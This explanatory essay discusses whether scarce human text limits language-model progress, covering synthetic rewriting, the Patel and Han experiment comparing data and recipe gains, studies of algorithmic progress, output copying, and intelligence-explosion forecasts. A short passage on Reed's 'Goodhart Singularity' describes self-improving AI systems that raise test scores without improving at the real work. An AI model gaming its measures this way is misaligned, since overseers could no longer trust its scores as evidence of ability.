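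The theorem does not determine how much of the available information a network has learned. Roberts and colleagues tested this by training the rewriting model on the same 5 billion human tokens as the new model and giving both the same number of parameters. The only outside text was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of human text and rewrites reached a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. The runs on human text alone began to overfit after about three epochs, so the rewrites may have worked partly as regularisation. Together with the results of Yang and colleagues, this is good evidence that generated text can make existing information easier to learn.

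Many of the larger gains also draw on information from outside the original dataset. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues gave their models, and the rewriting model in the 22-billion-parameter experiment added knowledge of programming. Kim and colleagues reply that rewriting helped more when the model being trained was larger, even though a larger model had less to learn from the same rewriting model. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters was no better than one with 8 billion. The rewriting model's knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains, but a laboratory training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use for rewriting.

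Rewriting is therefore an alternative to new architectures for learning more from each human token, but it cannot supply missing facts. In mathematics and programming, developers can keep adding information by checking new answers, provided they have enough suitable problems. People still have to observe and record most other facts about the world, including recent events and local knowledge.

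## Where past gains came from and what forecasters infer

A shortage of human-made data would slow progress most if better data had produced most of the gains so far. Patel believes it did, and he and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. They estimate that between 2019 and 2025, better text reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Earlier studies attributed much more of the progress to architecture, but they measured different things.

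### Seven recipes and seven corpora

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an open model recipe and a public text corpus. The recipes, which run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Ai2's OLMo-2 in 2025, cover the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The 2019 corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and filters it with much more sophisticated methods.

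They trained all 49 combinations once, with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations each. To estimate compute savings, they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations and repeated the runs at least three times. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest held-out loss.

Loss can't be used to rank the corpora, because each has its own held-out text and some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. If an old recipe needs 10¹⁹ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁸, the new recipe is four times as compute-efficient.

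These are savings in compute, and the savings in text are smaller. If model size and data shrink in equal proportion, a 3.7-fold saving in compute reduces the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.9. By this estimate, six years of published improvements to architecture and training methods roughly halved the text a small model needs.

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. The sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in the 49 scores, leaving 12% for interactions and noise. But their compute estimates suggest more overlap. Changing both the recipe and the corpus reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold if they were independent.

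If all three estimates use the 2019 combination as their baseline, the newer recipes save only another 1.25-fold after the corpus is updated, and the newer corpus saves about fourfold after the recipe is updated. Data contributes more in either order, but its lead is very large when the corpus is updated first and slight when the recipe is updated first.

### The limits of small runs

The largest of these runs used about 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Under the 20-token rule, a run of that size calls for about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText can supply that many tokens without repetition, so a larger corpus had no advantage from its size. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes scientific papers, code and patents, scored worse than OpenWebText, but Patel and Han expect it to do better at larger scales because it has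 more text.

They also warn that filtering may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, but a large one may learn something useful even from mediocre pages. Strict filtering can also force a developer to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, and overtraining increases the repetition.

The choice of tests affects the result too. Filters that favour educational pages should raise scores on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Different text would probably help on tests of programming or difficult problem-solving, so part of the 12-fold saving may reflect how closely the newer corpora match the OLMES tests.

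The experiment also understates the value of better models. Some innovations keep large training runs stable or make long contexts practical, which brings little benefit at this scale. Others save memory when the model is in use, which the experiment doesn't measure. Patel and Han think model research has contributed mainly by making much larger runs possible. The 3.7-fold estimate is also less certain than its error bars suggest, because they tuned only the learning rate and OLMo-2 came with recommended settings for small models.

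Most of the corpora are different selections from Common Crawl. Better selection gets more out of a limited stock of text, but developers can't repeat that gain indefinitely. Patel and Han did not test new sources, expert-written data or synthetic data.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) kept the training text fixed, removed or replaced one component of a small transformer at a time, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach a set loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs, an older recurrent design, they reduced it 7.9-fold at a small scale, well below the 21.7-fold reduction that multiplying the separate savings would give.

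They then trained LSTMs and transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−a for an old design and C^−b for a new one, where b is larger. The compute saved by switching then grows in proportion to

C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the compute the old design needs. If a is 80% of b, a 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the saving by ten, even though nobody has invented anything new in the meantime.

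Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this growth to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the training compute of notable models in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Adopting the 2022 compute-optimal rule reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted reduce it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is a factor of about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

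Patel and Han's experiment excludes both of these changes, because all seven recipes are transformers and each model had the best size for its budget. Their 3.7-fold saving can therefore be compared with the 2.6-fold saving from the remaining changes, and the two studies agree fairly well. Transformers could have produced most of the progress since 2012, and data could have produced most of the progress since 2019.

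The 352-fold figure is much less secure than the direct measurements, because it comes from extrapolating the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap, so a weak baseline could again explain part of an architecture's advantage. The exponents describe compute, and the study doesn't measure whether transformers need progressively less text.

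The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in 2024, provides another measurement with fixed data. Entrants try to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a set loss as quickly as possible. Starting from GPT-2's methods in 2019, the number of operations required has fallen about 1.6-fold a year, and changes to the architecture contributed most. Patel and Han's estimate for recipes is 1.24-fold a year. The competition may show faster progress because entrants adapt everything to one small model and one target, and some of their changes don't work at larger scales.

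### What published models can reveal

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a larger total in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used the results of hundreds of published models, rather than running training experiments, and fitted a formula in which efficiency improves at a steady rate. The formula implied that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, or nearly threefold a year.

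Ho, who works at Epoch AI, has since described several weaknesses in this estimate. With updated data, its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and correcting for that could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. It also counts anything else that improved over the years, including the training text, as algorithmic progress.

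Compute also grew throughout the period. If transformers save more compute at larger scales, a single switch to them looks like steady innovation for years afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

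| Study | What differed between models | Compute saving | Separates data from the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Everything that changed from 2012 to 2023 | 22,000-fold | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Architecture, training method and size | 7.9-fold measured, 3,360-fold extrapolated | Tests only the model |
| Patel and Han | Recipe and corpus, 2019 to 2025 | 3.7-fold from recipes, 12.0-fold from data | Yes, at small scale |

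Of these designs, only training every recipe on every corpus can compare the effect of data with the combined effect of everything else. Even this design can't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of the optimiser and other settings. That would require varying each of them separately, preferably with training budgets large enough to use up the smaller corpora.

A cost comparison suggests the same conclusion as Patel and Han's result, though it relies on guesses. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of training, a 600th of GPT-2's original cost. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes attributes roughly 8-fold of this reduction to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 6-fold to cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold to more efficient use of hardware. Some of the gain attributed to data may come from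 how developers used it, since GPT-2 trained for many epochs on a small corpus.

### Copying a rival's outputs

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel also treats how quickly competitors catch up as evidence that data is important. Anyone can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but those answers reveal little about its architecture or training settings. He argues that catching up would be harder if such details were the main source of progress.

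The lag is indeed short. From January 2026 to the end of May, the best models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. But successful copying doesn't show that data made the original model better. A model's answers reflect everything that made it good, including its architecture and the compute spent on it, and a competitor who trains on those answers benefits from all of it.

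Copying outputs also seems too weak to explain the whole catch-up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a best guess that copying reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not by the tenfold gap between many Chinese developers and the leaders. The reduction varies widely by subject. When DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the answers of its reasoning model R1, it was several-fold on a test of difficult science questions and far larger on a mathematics test. Smaller models also fall further short of the model they copy. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while the Qwen models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%.

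Methods also spread quickly, through papers, conversations and researchers who change jobs. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, several competitors built their own within months. An academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Architecture is therefore easier to copy than Patel's argument assumes, and we would expect a short lag whichever factor drives progress.

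The size of the lag on different tests is more informative. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI found them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills. This pattern fits the idea that copied answers help most on familiar kinds of questions. According to Interconnects, open models are most likely to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can check the answers. That would support Patel's emphasis on data, but the advantage would come from data that anyone can obtain without copying a rival.

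### Three kinds of shortage

Forecasters disagree about what these limits mean once AI systems do most AI research. Some expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI, the resulting systems improve those methods faster, and progress accelerates without many more chips. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data shortages would slow this process but argues that it would still accelerate.

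The argument involves three kinds of data shortage. A shortage of quantity means too little material of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the examples demonstrate the right skills poorly. A shortage of coverage means the data don't show some skills at all, for example when a collection contains finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

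Forethought regards the quantity of data as a minor problem during the explosion, because researchers can use the same text in every experiment and the aim is to get more from it. Quality is a harder problem, because the current methods, filtering human writing and hiring experts, can't provide examples far better than the best human work. AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or solving problems with checkable answers.

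Training data would also contain little about new methods. Models work well with today's transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about them. An AI system that invented a replacement would have almost no such material to learn from, and might do research less well with the new design than with the old one. It could write the missing tutorials, but that would take compute and delay the next step.

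The conclusion depends on these delays lengthening each advance by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 7.5 months, which is slower but still accelerating. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time. However, checking answers may get harder as the work moves further beyond human ability, and each delay could then be proportionally longer than the last. The argument offers little evidence against that possibility because nobody has yet observed several such steps.

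Gains that grow with scale also complicate forecasts of whether software progress will accelerate. Forecasters often summarise research productivity with a number r, such that each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Forethought grants that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. An r of 1.5 would then fall to 0.75, and progress would fade instead of accelerating.

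Forethought classes this as a limit on compute rather than data. But if past gains depended on making models and datasets larger together, a developer with plenty of chips and little new text could face the same problem. Better data might partly compensate. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could improve a corpus simply by testing many filters, a task well suited to AI systems. But they would still be selecting from a limited stock of text.

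### Practice that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks the shortage of coverage is far more serious. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre could score ever higher on tests without getting better at the work those tests are meant to represent.

Reed argues that skill comes from practice, and that text about a task usually doesn't record anyone doing it. A model can write good advice about the board game Dominion and still play badly. Programming is unusual because the text is the work itself. For negotiating or running a company, there is often no usable record of what people did and whether it worked. Where those records are missing, even learning a thousand times more from each example wouldn't help.

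Reed thinks simulations would not fill the gap, because their designers need to know what success looks like. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. Markets are harder still to simulate, since customers often reveal what they want only when someone offers it. He concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy before it can learn most jobs.

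Forethought agrees that AI systems would need real data after an intelligence explosion, but expects them to need very little. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of recorded experience. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could probably learn most of the job from that. Companies might refuse to share their data, but exclusive agreements could reassure some, and competition would push the rest to share. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

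So the disagreement is largely about whether AI systems can develop a good learning method before they have practised most tasks. Forethought points out that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero algorithm, which learns by playing against itself, mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer was first used for language and later worked for images and sound. Reed doubts that researchers could judge a general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

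The history of vision transformers fits both positions. The design transferred to images, but it needed a new training recipe to catch up with convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone. Researchers could find one quickly because ImageNet gave immediate feedback, which many jobs don't provide. Recording a thousand managers for four months would capture many decisions, but not how they turned out two years later.

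Forethought's case also depends on AI finding a way to learn at least as efficiently as a person does. Forethought is unsure whether training a network from scratch will ever be that efficient, and also counts on better learning within the prompt, synthetic data and entirely new approaches.

Developers may not need models that learn as efficiently as humans to automate common work. Patel notes that they can spread the cost of training over billions of uses, while a person who had to read every public program before writing one would never be worth training. If data for one skill cost $1 billion, that would be ten cents per use over ten billion uses, but $100,000 per use over ten thousand. Inefficient training therefore makes sense for common tasks, but rare ones remain uneconomic unless models learn them from much less data. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly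 involve problems far from anything in the training data.

### A rising index

Capabilities have not stalled so far. On Epoch AI's capability index, the highest score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026. The trend since the first reasoning models is 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models that led between March 2023 and February 2025.

Scores have also risen considerably without larger disclosed training sets. Qwen3-235B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 140 in April 2025. A year later, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149 after training on 33 trillion. The cause of the gain is unclear, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about twice as much pre-training compute and its developers may have had better text or better methods.

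Data may still have been scarce, because developers who ran short of good text could have made up for it with more compute, reinforcement learning, synthetic documents or examples from paid experts. Forethought believes this happened in 2025, when limited web text held progress back but new training methods kept the overall pace up. The index measures only the combined result, so it can't show how much faster scores would have risen with more human writing.

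It also covers the skills that benchmarks can measure, which are often those for which developers can check answers and generate practice problems. A model could gain many points while learning little about work that nobody has recorded. To measure how much the scarcity of text has limited progress, a developer would have to train two leading models with the same compute and methods, one of them on much more new human text of equal quality. If that text does not exist, the nearest substitute is to withhold part of an existing corpus from one model, which requires a second full-scale training run.
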